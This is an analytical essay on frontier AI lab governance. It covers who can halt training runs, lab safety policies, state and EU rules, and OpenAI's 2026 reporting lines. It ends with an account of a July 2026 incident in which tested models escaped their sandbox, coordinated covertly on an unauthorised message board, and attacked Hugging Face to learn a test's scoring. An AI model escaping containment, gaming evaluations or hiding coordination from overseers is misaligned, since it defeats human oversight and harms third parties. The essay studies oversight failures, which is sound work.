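OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but Astra became Critical before the update was done. On 18 August the company was still rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework still in progress. OpenAI now believes that a lab should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a comprehensive argument from evidence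 about the risks, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. If OpenAI adopts this rule, its main check would move from release to training, and whoever approves the documentation could in effect stop a run.

### Anthropic's promise to stop training

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company promised to pause scaling or delay releases whenever its ability to build more powerful models outpaced its ability to follow the safety procedures those models required. The procedures were grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Each level had one standard for releasing a model and another for protecting its weights.

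Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which applied from May 2025 to February 2026, gave the main decisions to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of making the policy work. They decided whether a model had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards were sufficient. The officer also approved training and release decisions under the policy and had to tell the board promptly about any serious breach. If a model needed stronger safeguards than Anthropic could provide straight away, the company had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. The chief executive and the officer could approve temporary measures that gave the same assurance as the stronger safeguards. If no such measures were possible, Anthropic had to impose tougher restrictions, which could include pausing training.

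Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, took on the officer role in 2024, according to AI Productivity. In the three lines model, a chief scientist belongs to the first line, which others are supposed to check. Kaplan presumably understood the models much better than an outside risk manager would have, and had the seniority to stop a run. But stopping one would have meant going against the research effort he helped lead.

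Anthropic's old policy gave security staff some leverage. The company could not keep training models beyond a certain capability until it met the matching security standard, so a security team that was not ready could in principle delay research, even though it had no veto. In practice, the policy pushed Anthropic to invest in protecting its model weights, for example by limiting how fast data could leave its systems.

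However, Anthropic could also change the standard. The previous version had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. On 14 May 2025, in what it called a minor revision, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders. It activated ASL-3 protections later that month. The narrower standard may have been more realistic, since stopping a skilled employee with authorised access is extremely hard, but Anthropic was setting the requirement while trying to meet it.

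### What changed in February 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause, which worked as a binary trigger, in favour of more flexible responses. According to TIME, Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was leading the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The new version also introduced public roadmaps with detailed safety goals, and Risk Reports that estimate the risk from all the company's deployed models. Anthropic (2026) presented these as ways to make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

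One reason for the change was competition. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor reported. If the more careful lab stops and the others continue, the world may get the same dangerous models from less careful companies. But the old policy already let Anthropic relax its commitments if rivals weren't keeping similar ones, which makes this argument less decisive. OpenAI's framework also lets it lower its safeguards if it confirms that a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without them, but only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. OpenAI must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival.

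A better reason is that it was hard to tell whether the trigger had been met. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic judged that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It had faced the same difficulty with biological weapons. It adopted ASL-3 protections in 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. Months of further work, including a large randomised trial, did not produce compelling evidence that the risk was high. A lab could remain this uncertain for years, and a rule to stop until the risk is clearly low would then mean a very long pause.

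The third reason was security. The old policy implied that more capable models would eventually need protection from state-backed hackers. Defenders of the rewrite thought Anthropic might build such models within two years, and saw no plausible way to protect them in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting its models so severely that the effect was similar. They also worried that staff would focus on meeting the exact terms of an expensive rule and neglect routine security work that protects against more kinds of attack.

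Critics of the new policy say a company has a conflict of interest when it judges its own risks. They want labs to commit in advance because a vaguer policy leaves more room for motivated reasoning. Some had predicted long before the February 2026 rewrite that Anthropic would not keep its old promise to pause for as long as its safeguards required, and they saw the rewrite as confirmation.

The critics are right that something valuable was lost, though it may not have been an actual pause. Suppose a model crosses a threshold while the security team is two months behind. Whoever wanted to continue under the old policy had to find an equally safe substitute, whereas the new policy puts much more of the burden on whoever wants to stop, who must persuade the company's leaders. That favours research over security when the evidence is unclear, which it usually will be. The defenders can reply that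 a company unwilling to follow a rule will rewrite it, as Anthropic did, so the old default offered less protection than it seemed to.

After readers raised questions, Anthropic clarified in April that it could still pause development whenever it chose, even if the policy did not require it. This gave nobody new authority, since any company can stop its own training. Anthropic later decided to delay its next pretraining run, which shows that a lab may slow down without a rule requiring it. But that delay was for weeks, whereas the old promise had no time limit.

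### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to represent the public's interest in how the company develops AI. Its trustees are separate from Anthropic's management and choose a majority of the company's board. Version 3.2 of the policy, from April 2026, let the trustees request an outside review of a Risk Report and approve Anthropic's choice of reviewers. It also required the company to brief them regularly.

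These powers make it harder for management to control what the trustees know, which is useful if the main danger is a distorted estimate of risk, but they don't include the power to halt a run. To stop training against management's wishes, the trustees would have to work through the directors they choose, who could overrule or replace the chief executive. Those directors also owe duties to shareholders, as Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, pointed out. Because this process would be slow, the Trust might influence a decision about training planned for next year but could hardly affect one that had to be made the same night.

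An employee who thinks that Anthropic is breaking its policy can also report it internally. In February 2026, the company expanded its channels for these reports and added a way to make informal inquiries first. This could help a junior security engineer who is unsure whether a shortcut violates the policy, provided that the question doesn't go to the person who took the shortcut.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

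Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets out Critical Capability Levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without mitigation. Under the February 2025 version, when a model approached one of these levels, staff prepared a response plan for approval by internal bodies such as the company's AGI Safety Council. In September 2025, the company extended formal safety reviews from public launches to large internal deployments of models that could accelerate AI research. These reviews happen closer to training, but they still cover the use of a model that already exists.

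Under Meta's first framework, also from February 2025, the company would stop development and limit access to a small number of experts if a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe and Meta could not reduce the risk enough. Research and product teams assessed the remaining risk, with help from other reviewers if necessary, and a leadership team decided whether to approve the model for release.

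In the same month, Microsoft promised to pause development and deployment if it found a risk it couldn't sufficiently mitigate. The executives in charge of its AI governance programme, or their delegates, make the final decision on deployment. The board and internal audit oversee the process, as they do the rest of the company's risk management.

xAI's 2025 framework is much less specific about authority. The company planned to appoint "risk owners" to deal with particular dangers, and said that it would temporarily shut down a system if keeping it running would materially and unjustifiably increase the chance of a catastrophe. It did not identify who would make that decision.

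The table compares the six companies' rules. The versions for the last four companies date from 2025.

| Company | Who recommends | Who decides | Who can overrule | Is training covered? | The CISO's role | Who must hear of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Chief executive or delegate | Board | Yes, for Critical models | None in deciding; may propose changes to the second document | Safety and Security Committee |
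| Anthropic | Staff who assess the model | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer (version 2.2) | Board, through its general powers | Pause required in some cases until February 2026, mostly optional since | None set | Board, of serious breaches (version 2.2); the Trust, in regular briefings |
| Google DeepMind | Staff who prepare the response plan | Internal safety and compliance councils | Not stated | Mainly release and some internal use | None set | Governments, if a serious risk to the public remains |
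| Meta | Research, product and review teams | A leadership team | Not stated | Yes, at the highest risk level | None set | Not stated |
| Microsoft | Staff who assess the model | Executives in charge of AI governance | Board oversees, with no stated veto | Yes, if the company can't mitigate a risk | None set | Not stated |
| xAI | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Only as an emergency shutdown | None set | Law enforcement, in an emergency |

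Four of the six companies have at some point promised to stop development under certain conditions, but none gives its security chief a vote on whether those conditions hold. In the frameworks, security is a standard that the company must meet, and someone other than the security chief decides whether the company has met it.

### The EU's code of practice

The EU's code comes closest to requiring independence, since the executive who monitors risk may not also run research. Labs should also give everyone who helps manage risk enough staff, money, information and computing power to do so. As part of risk culture, labs should let staff challenge decisions about risk, and should ensure that risk assessors' reporting lines and incentives, including pay, leave them independent enough to be unbiased.

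A lab that signs the code also promises to continue developing a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. If they aren't, the lab must reduce them before continuing, for example by adding safeguards. But the lab sets the criteria and chooses who applies them, so the code doesn't give any particular person the power to stop a training run.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the AI Act. The Act lets the European Commission ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which again gives the regulator power over the product but very little over the training run.

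OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework includes a public summary of how it follows the code. The summary assigns oversight to the directors of OpenAI Ireland Limited, the subsidiary that provides the company's models in the EU. It does not identify the executives who own the risks or the one who monitors them. The directors of an Irish subsidiary seem unlikely to be able to stop a training run at the parent company in California, though they could presumably refuse to offer the finished model in Europe.

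### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known by its bill number, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers of the largest models that have annual revenues above $500 million. Each must publish a frontier AI framework and follow it. Among other things, the framework must describe:

- the internal governance practices that ensure the company follows its own processes
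- how the company protects unreleased model weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders
- how it manages catastrophic risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight

The law leaves the content largely to the company. It does not require a CISO, any other named officer, or anyone independent of research. On governance, OpenAI says it maintains "internal governance structures and practices designed to meet the requirements of applicable laws", which is circular. For details of who decides, it refers readers to an appendix of its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI describes that framework as going beyond the law in places, so it is unclear how far California could enforce the appendix.

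This two-document arrangement has become common. TensorFeed reports that Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy. The law gives companies a reason to do this, because a lab can face a civil penalty for breaking a promise in its legal framework. A cautious lawyer would therefore put any promise to halt training in the voluntary document. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, so the fine alone would not be enough reason to stop training in the earlier example, where a delay cost $40 million.

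SB 53's whistleblower rules are probably more useful to security staff. They protect employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which plausibly includes a security engineer who guards model weights. A lab may not punish these employees for telling the authorities or a manager about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with officers and directors every quarter.

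So if the chief research officer suppresses a security engineer's warning, the law gives the engineer a way to reach the board. But the warning could take three months to get there, and the training run may be over by then. The engineer is also protected only if they have reasonable cause to believe that the danger is catastrophic, which in California means that it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion in damage. Many good reasons to pause a run involve much smaller dangers.

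### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was stronger when the legislature passed it in June 2025. That version required developers to put senior personnel in charge of compliance and banned releasing any model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with language modelled on California's law. It was due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

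Even the original ban covered only release. A lab could have trained a model however dangerous it was, and the senior personnel could have included the head of research. The final version gives developers 72 hours to report an incident after learning of it, while California allows 15 days for most incidents and the EU's code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. All these deadlines apply only after an incident, and none of the three laws expressly requires a lab to tell anyone that its security chief wanted to stop a training run and was overruled.

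The RAISE Act also places a new AI office within New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates the state's banks and insurers. The department already has a detailed rule about security chiefs.

### What financial rules add

Section 500.4 of the department's cybersecurity regulation, 23 NYCRR Part 500, requires every company the regulation covers to have a CISO, who is responsible for running the security programme and enforcing the company's policy. At least once a year, the CISO must report in writing to the board or its equivalent on the state of the programme and on plans to fix any serious weaknesses. The CISO must report significant incidents without waiting for the annual report. The board must understand enough about cybersecurity to oversee the programme, and must confirm that management has provided enough resources. Another section requires the CISO and the chief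 executive to sign the company's yearly statement on whether it complied.

That signature gives the CISO some bargaining power. If the chief executive overrules the CISO all year, the CISO may refuse to sign a clean statement in the spring. But the regulation doesn't specify who the CISO's boss should be, so a bank can comply even if its CISO reports to the head of IT.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to financial firms since January 2025. Article 6 requires all but the smallest firms to give responsibility for overseeing technology risk to a control function, meaning a department that checks others' work. That function must be independent enough to avoid conflicts of interest. Firms must also keep risk management, control and internal audit separate from one another, using the three lines model or something similar. DORA does not require anyone to hold the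 title of CISO.

| Rule | Does it require a named officer? | Does it require independence? | Does it give anyone power to stop training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Defined roles, but no particular post | Yes, between running research and monitoring risk | The company must not proceed if risks are unacceptable, but no person is specified |
| SB 53 | No | No | No |
| RAISE Act | Senior personnel, in the bill of June 2025 | No | No; the June 2025 bill banned some releases |
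| 23 NYCRR 500.4 | Yes, a CISO | No, but the CISO must report to the board | No |
| DORA, Article 6 | A control function, but no particular post | Yes | No |

The financial rules either require the board to hear from the security chief or separate the chief from the people under review, but neither measure lets the chief veto the firm's business decisions. A lab that adopted both would still have to decide who can stop a training run.

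In the first lab in the 2 a.m. example, the CISO reports to the chief research officer and only the research engineer can stop a run. The lab could operate legally in California if it published and followed its framework. Under the EU's code, it would need an executive outside research to monitor the risks, but the CISO could still report to the chief research officer. New York's bank regulator would also accept that reporting line if the CISO reported to the board as well. Only DORA would probably require a different reporting line, because the CISO's team would be overseeing technology risk while working for the executive whose clusters create much of it.

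## Where security and safety leaders sit in the labs' reporting lines

The law mostly lets a lab decide whom its security chief reports to, and the lab can change that with a memo to staff. OpenAI changed its reporting lines three times between March and August 2026. By the end of the summer, its safety teams were part of the research organisation, and its security teams reportedly answered to the executive who also ran products and sales. Much of this became public because reporters saw internal memos, which are good evidence of the formal reporting lines on a given date but weaker evidence of who had influence.

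### The chief executive steps back

Until March 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, directly oversaw both safety and security. According to The Information, he told staff that month that he had given this up to concentrate on raising capital, supply chains and building data centres. He also told them that the company had finished the initial development of its next major model.

Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, took over safety, and Greg Brockman, its president and co-founder, took over security. This comes from Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers*, a blog post that summarises The Information's reporting. Chen later reorganised the safety teams himself, in July, which supports the claim about him. The evidence for Brockman's role is weaker. The post also confuses Chen's job with that of a chief risk officer.

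OpenAI had already made Chen responsible in 2025 for progress in both safety and capability, so the March change may have altered less than it seems. Altman also formally kept the final decision under the Preparedness Framework, but he would now rely on reports from teams that other executives managed. If the main danger is that someone softens a risk estimate before it reaches him, the change somewhat increased that danger.

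The split also affected who could check whom. In the 2 a.m. example, the safety researcher and the research engineer would now both work for Chen, and the security engineer for Brockman. The security engineer would therefore be the only one of the three with a boss outside research, and a dispute between security and research would have to go up to Altman.

### Safety moves into research

In July, OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, its vice-president of research and head of alignment, whose title became vice-president of research and safety. Maxwell Zeff of Wired, who saw Chen's memo announcing the change, reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at the company, became interim head under Glaese. According to aidatumpoint's commentary on the change, *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, Glaese reports to Chen.

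Heidecke had held the post since 2024. His work included aligning models, using rules to reward good behaviour in training, and testing for dangerous capabilities, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. His department therefore both helped make models safe and judged whether they were safe.

Chen's explanation was that OpenAI was training models much faster and releasing them at shorter intervals, which had created "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". He wanted safety staff to have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models, products and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a product. aidatumpoint went further, reading the memo as presenting speed as both the cause of the problem and the reason safety could not slow things down.

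That last reading seems a little harsh, because early objections are easier to act on than late ones. But being involved earlier doesn't necessarily give someone more influence. If Glaese, Chen and Jain disagree about whether a run is safe, the most senior of them is also the one whose schedule would slip if the run were paused. Anthropic made a similar choice in 2024, when it appointed its chief science officer as Responsible Scaling Officer.

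The new chain is also long. If the person in charge of testing hacking abilities thinks the next run is too dangerous, the concern has to pass through Jain, Glaese and Chen before it reaches Altman. If each of them passes on 70% of the serious concerns they hear, Altman hears about 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), compared with 70% if there were only one manager in between. With a second route, such as the Safety Advisory Group independently bringing him 30% of the same concerns, he would hear about 54%. These numbers are invented, and managers presumably pass on the most alarming concerns more reliably than the rest.

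Jain's interim status also matters because an interim head who wants the permanent job needs the approval of the people she may have to contradict. OpenAI was calling her "our head of safety" by 18 August, without "interim", though it isn't clear whether her appointment had changed.

By The Next Web's count, this was the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research lead. The company had also closed several specialised teams:

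- Superalignment, which began in 2023 with a promise of 20% of the company's computing power, ended in May 2024 after both its leaders left.
- AGI Readiness ended in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned.
- Mission Alignment lasted 16 months and ended in February 2026, when its leader, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist. He announced in July that he was leaving.

These closures show how heavily each team's standing depended on its leader. Two came after the people in charge left, so not all of them show a company deciding that it had too many safety staff. A department with a permanent budget and a role in the decision process should survive a resignation more easily.

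### The argument over the Preparedness team

The Preparedness team assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause a catastrophe and designed ways to contain them. Its head already ranked below the company's top executives. When OpenAI advertised the job in December 2025, it placed the post within Safety Systems, Heidecke's department, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025). The new head would set risk thresholds and decide when a model needed more safeguards or limits on its release. OpenAI offered a base salary of $550,000 plus equity, which creates a conflict of interest.

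OpenAI had trouble keeping a head of preparedness. It reassigned Aleksander Mądry from the role in mid-2024. Two other executives then oversaw the work, but one left the company and the other moved to recruiting. In February 2026, OpenAI hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic, and he ran the team for about five months.

The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had shut down its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after models under evaluation escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Senior staff in existing teams took over its work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI disputed the report on 18 August. A spokesperson told The Next Web (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026) that OpenAI had "not disbanded the Preparedness team". The spokesperson said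 the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

Both accounts describe specialists who each handle one kind of risk, but they differ on whether those specialists still form a team. Scandinaro moved to work on one of the three subjects, the implications of self-improving AI.

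Brockman defended the change by saying that OpenAI's advances called for "more robust" safeguards and that the new structure would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. There is a reasonable case for the change because, as The Next Web points out, a central risk team's warnings can be filed and forgotten, and its members may not be the people who know the models best.

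The drawback is that nobody below Jain sees all the risks together, and some dangers depend on a combination of capabilities. A model that is fairly good at both hacking and AI research might be able to tamper with its own training, even if neither skill alone would alarm the specialist who covers it. A head of preparedness watched for such combinations full-time, but Jain has to do it while running the rest of the safety organisation.

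The new arrangement also affects who is accountable for a decision afterwards. With a named team, regulators and staff could identify the people who had made the assessment. The Next Web noted that OpenAI had not said who the new subject leaders were. The company did slow down its next model in August, so the new arrangement evidently led to caution, or at least allowed it. The timing alone doesn't show whether the old team would have acted sooner.

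### Security under the head of products

News reports have called two people OpenAI's CISO. Dane Stuckey, previously CISO of the data analytics company Palantir, joined in October 2024 to lead OpenAI's cybersecurity work, according to SecurityWeek's *Dane Stuckey Joins OpenAI as CISO*. Storyboard18's *OpenAI CISO Matt Knight steps down after over five years* (2026) uses the same title for Knight, a vice-president who had joined in 2020 and announced his departure in January 2026. The overlap makes it hard to tell which of them had ultimate responsibility, so Schuett's warning against splitting it applies here too.

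If all the security teams moved to Brockman in March, the CISO also reported to him, perhaps through another manager. Brockman is not the head of research, so this appears to meet the demand for separation, but he was already leading OpenAI's product teams, and in July he also took charge of go-to-market strategy, or how the company sells its products. In August, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) described him as getting involved at every level of the company, with the aim of overtaking Anthropic among business customers.

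A head of products is an unusual boss for a CISO, and debates about reporting lines rarely consider one. He loses less than a research chief when a single experiment stops, and a break-in that scares customers would hurt him directly, so he might support strong protection for customers' data. But he might oppose a long pause in training the next flagship model, because it would leave him with nothing new to sell. The separation rule in the EU's code would bar both Chen and Brockman from monitoring risk, so OpenAI would need someone else for that role.

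Brockman also had a commercial interest in security. In September, OpenAI invited 300 security leaders to its headquarters, where he was due to announce wider access to its tools for operators of critical infrastructure (Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI is hosting 300 security leaders at its HQ on Thursday*). The company's new chief revenue officer, Dali Rajic, came from the cybersecurity firm Wiz. In August, Brockman told Rajic's predecessor, Denise Dresser, that her time at the company was ending after eight months, according to The Information's November article *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety*. The headline links this commercial push to a conflict over safety.

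Selling security is different from being secure, although the two share staff and expertise. Selling it gives OpenAI a reason to protect its own systems well, because a security vendor that gets hacked loses credibility, but it also makes a model's hacking ability valuable. When a new model is unusually good at breaking into networks, the sales team sees a better product even though the security chief sees a threat to the research cluster. At OpenAI, both would take their case to the same executive, who can remove the head of sales and presumably the head of security too.

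Responsibility for securing OpenAI's internal systems also went recently to Thibault Sottiaux, who oversees product development, two people told Reuters (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, AsiaOne, 2026). One of them said that Sottiaux reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers in August to improve its security infrastructure.

The practical advantage of this is that Sottiaux already had engineers and could move them, while a CISO would have to ask for them. The weakness will show when a product falls behind schedule, because the person who wants the engineers back will also decide whether the security work is finished. Someone outside the product organisation should make that judgment. On 2 November, OpenAI announced that researchers from Cathedral, a security company, would use its models to attack its defences alongside its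 own teams. Outside testers can find vulnerabilities, but OpenAI's managers still decide which ones to fix first.

### Years of warnings from staff

Five people told Reuters that some OpenAI employees raised security concerns with senior leaders and the board long before these changes, and even before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. Some came away believing that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

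Their main complaint was that too many people could see too much. OpenAI kept most of its code in one shared repository, so anyone with access to it could see the technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. Much of its research documentation was on GitHub and Slack. AsiaOne reports that the volume of code may once have deterred intruders, but AI agents can now search it.

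OpenAI responded that it invests heavily in security and is one of the most targeted organisations in the world. It said it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls, and that its shared repository does not contain model weights. Both OpenAI and one of the five sources said the company had restricted access to sensitive work, so the complaints may describe an earlier period, when access was less restricted, better than late 2026.

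An OpenAI engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, was arrested in October. US authorities charged him with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. According to a court filing, he had also used an AI tool for employees to find internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia. Neither alleged act required a sophisticated attack. The charge remains an allegation, but it could reasonably make a former employee feel that the warnings were about a real risk.

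Will DePue, a researcher who resigned from OpenAI in April 2026, argued on X that competition means AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". If he is right, having the CISO report to a different executive would change little, because every executive would face the same competition. His claim is probably too strong, since OpenAI has since moved a quarter of its production engineers and accepted long delays to research. However, it did so after a public incident, and earlier warnings had reportedly achieved much less.

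Two employees also e-mailed top executives months before the July incident, saying that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times investigation carried by The Straits Times. The warning reached the right people, but none of them was prepared to let the schedule slip.

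In July 2026 OpenAI's board included Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, and Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who chairs its Safety and Security Committee. Their expertise makes OpenAI a partial exception to the worry that directors know too little to act on a CISO's warning. But it is unclear from Reuters' account which directors heard the complaints or when, and some may have been made before either man joined the board.

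Going to the board can also put an employee's job at risk. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he had written a memo arguing that the company's security was far too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets. He said that he shared the memo with a couple of directors after a serious security incident, and that the company gave him a formal warning. OpenAI dismissed him in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He said that the leak was a brainstorming document on safety that he had sent to outside researchers for comment, and that managers told him the memo was a major reason they fired him rather than warning him again. OpenAI denied that his security concerns led to his dismissal.

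Outsiders can't tell which account of his dismissal is right. Either way, his colleagues could see that he had written to the board about security and later lost his job, and that alone might discourage others from doing the same. A researcher who writes to directors over the heads of management looks disloyal. This is a good reason to have the CISO meet privately with a board committee every quarter, because the CISO can then raise concerns as part of the job without seeming disloyal.

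### What listed companies have to disclose

Microsoft, Meta, and Google DeepMind's owner, Alphabet, are publicly traded, so they must follow a cybersecurity disclosure rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted in July 2023. Each year, a company must describe how its board oversees cyber risk and which board committee, if any, is responsible for that oversight. It must also state which management positions or committees are responsible for the risk, what relevant expertise those people have, and whether they report to the board.

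Like New York's rule for banks, this rule does not specify whom the CISO should report to. The required disclosure also covers the whole company. Alphabet's annual report describes risks to a business with billions of users, and such a general description could easily obscure the security of one research cluster at Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both been planning to sell shares to the public, would have the same duty if listed. Their disclosures would help outsiders identify the responsible officers but would reveal little about who can stop a training run.

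In May 2024, after severe criticism of its security, Microsoft announced that part of its senior leaders' pay would depend on progress in meeting security goals, and that it would place deputy CISOs in its product divisions. This puts security staff close to the work and gives senior leaders a financial reason to listen to them. The programme was company-wide, so it isn't evidence of how Microsoft treats AI training in particular. Still, a lab could easily apply a similar rule to its chief research officer, whose bonus could fall if a model escaped from its sandbox.

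### What an organisation chart leaves out

An org chart is most useful for showing who settles a disagreement and who sets someone's goals and pay, but it goes out of date quickly. On 16 July, The Information listed more than 30 people with power at OpenAI, out of roughly 4,500 employees. It said Brockman reported to Altman and spent most of his time writing code. A month later, a source told Axios that Brockman was "a founder in founder mode" who was meeting more customers and teams than ever. His reporting line could have stayed the same while the attention he had left for security changed a great deal.

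Organization charts also make people with similar titles look equally powerful. After OpenAI reassigned Mądry in 2024, a former senior employee said that Mądry had at one point been the only person with a safety-focused role "who was empowered at all", according to Obsolete's *top openai catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. That is one person's opinion, and former employees may be harsher than current ones. But if it is even roughly true, an outsider who counted the safety posts on a chart that year would have badly overestimated how many people could slow anything down.

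Conversely, someone with no formal authority over training may have great influence because the chief executive trusts them, or because they are the only person who understands the cluster. That influence tends to end when the person leaves, and in July 2026 alone OpenAI lost its head of safety systems, its chief futurist and Sandhini Agarwal, a former leader of safety teams.

Records of what happened when people disagreed would be better evidence than an org chart. If a CISO objected to ten training runs in a year, the records could show how many went ahead unchanged, how many the company modified, and how long each objection took to reach someone who could act on it. A CISO who never objects might be timid, or might be settling problems so early that no objection is necessary, and the org chart would look the same in both cases.

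## How warnings were handled in OpenAI's July 2026 security incident

In July 2026, AI models escaped the isolated environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. They took over parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and attacked Hugging Face, seemingly to learn how the test's scoring worked. About 1,200 agents, each a copy of a model working on its own task, used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

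OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. Different people had different information, so the incident is a good test of whether it matters more whom security staff report to or what information they receive.

Nearly all the evidence about who knew what comes from OpenAI, which published a technical report and a shorter blog post on 26 August. METR's investigators spent six days at the company, but they studied the models' behaviour. OpenAI limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July and could redact non-public information. They did not assess the quality of OpenAI's safeguards or of its own investigation. METR can therefore corroborate OpenAI's account of the attack much better than its account of who missed the warnings. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Outside lawyers were closely involved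 in OpenAI's response, and the company had good reason to be careful about admitting fault.

### Late May: a team sees the first signs

The agents began leaving messages for each other on 12 May, during training, by misusing an internal service that supplied them with software. By 26 May some had reached the internet without permission. Around that time, "an internal team" noticed the messages and the internet access, according to OpenAI's technical report.

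OpenAI did not identify the team. It could have been part of research, safety or security, and it is unclear whether it had the power to stop a training run. Several researchers later told METR that these models had tended to create improvised message boards since at least May, but the researchers may have learned this only after the attack.

The team may not have thought it was looking at a security breach. Models in training often cheat, and OpenAI describes most of this as simple shortcuts, such as finding the answer on a public website. Researchers who deal with such shortcuts every week might see a model's unauthorised internet access as one more fault in a training task, while a security engineer would be more likely to ask how the model got out.

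### 27 June: responders decide not to stop the test

On 27 June, a security tool flagged systematic probing of the research network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software flaws, and discovered that the agents were using an internal service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test.

The technical report describes an event that the blog post's timeline leaves out. Responders to an alert correctly worked out what was happening and judged that it could continue. The day before, agents had gained administrator control of the service, but responders apparently did not discover this until 5 July.

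Their advice is easier to understand because a hacking test is meant to produce hacking, so an alert can look like a sign that the test is working. To see the problem, a responder had to know which systems the agents had permission to attack. This supports keeping security staff close to the research, since someone who knew the test well might have recognised the problem at once.

OpenAI said only that the on-call staff, who could have argued for a stop, "advised" against one. That could mean that someone else made the decision, or that nobody took the question any further.

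### 5 to 7 July: repair and restart

The agents were so active that the service crashed late on 4 July. The next day, responders opened a security incident and found that someone had gained administrator control of the service. They took it offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used. On 6 July they told the service's developer about the flaw and brought a rebuilt version online. The rebuild also happened to erase the message board.

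The leaders of this response clearly had the power to interrupt research, because OpenAI paused several evaluations while they worked. According to METR, OpenAI approved a restart on 7 July, but METR did not identify who approved it. The first agents in METR's data started at about 21:00 UTC that evening, and agents were on the internet again just after midnight.

OpenAI's central finding about its own organisation is that, during these three days, the message board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. Without that knowledge, they could reasonably see the problem as a flaw in one piece of software. If they had known that the agents were sharing their discoveries, they would have had reason to expect the agents to look for another way out and tell each other when they found it.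 The repair fixed the flaw, but the same models then returned to the same test and still had reasons to cheat.

The finding is harder to explain because responders had already connected the message board to ExploitGym on 27 June, eight days before the July incident. The information had therefore spread beyond the research team to people whose job was to respond to security alerts, but it still did not reach the leaders of the next response.

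The leaders' ignorance of the earlier signs does not fully excuse the restart. They knew that someone had taken control of an internal service that the agents used, and that was arguably enough reason to keep the most dangerous tests paused for longer than two days.

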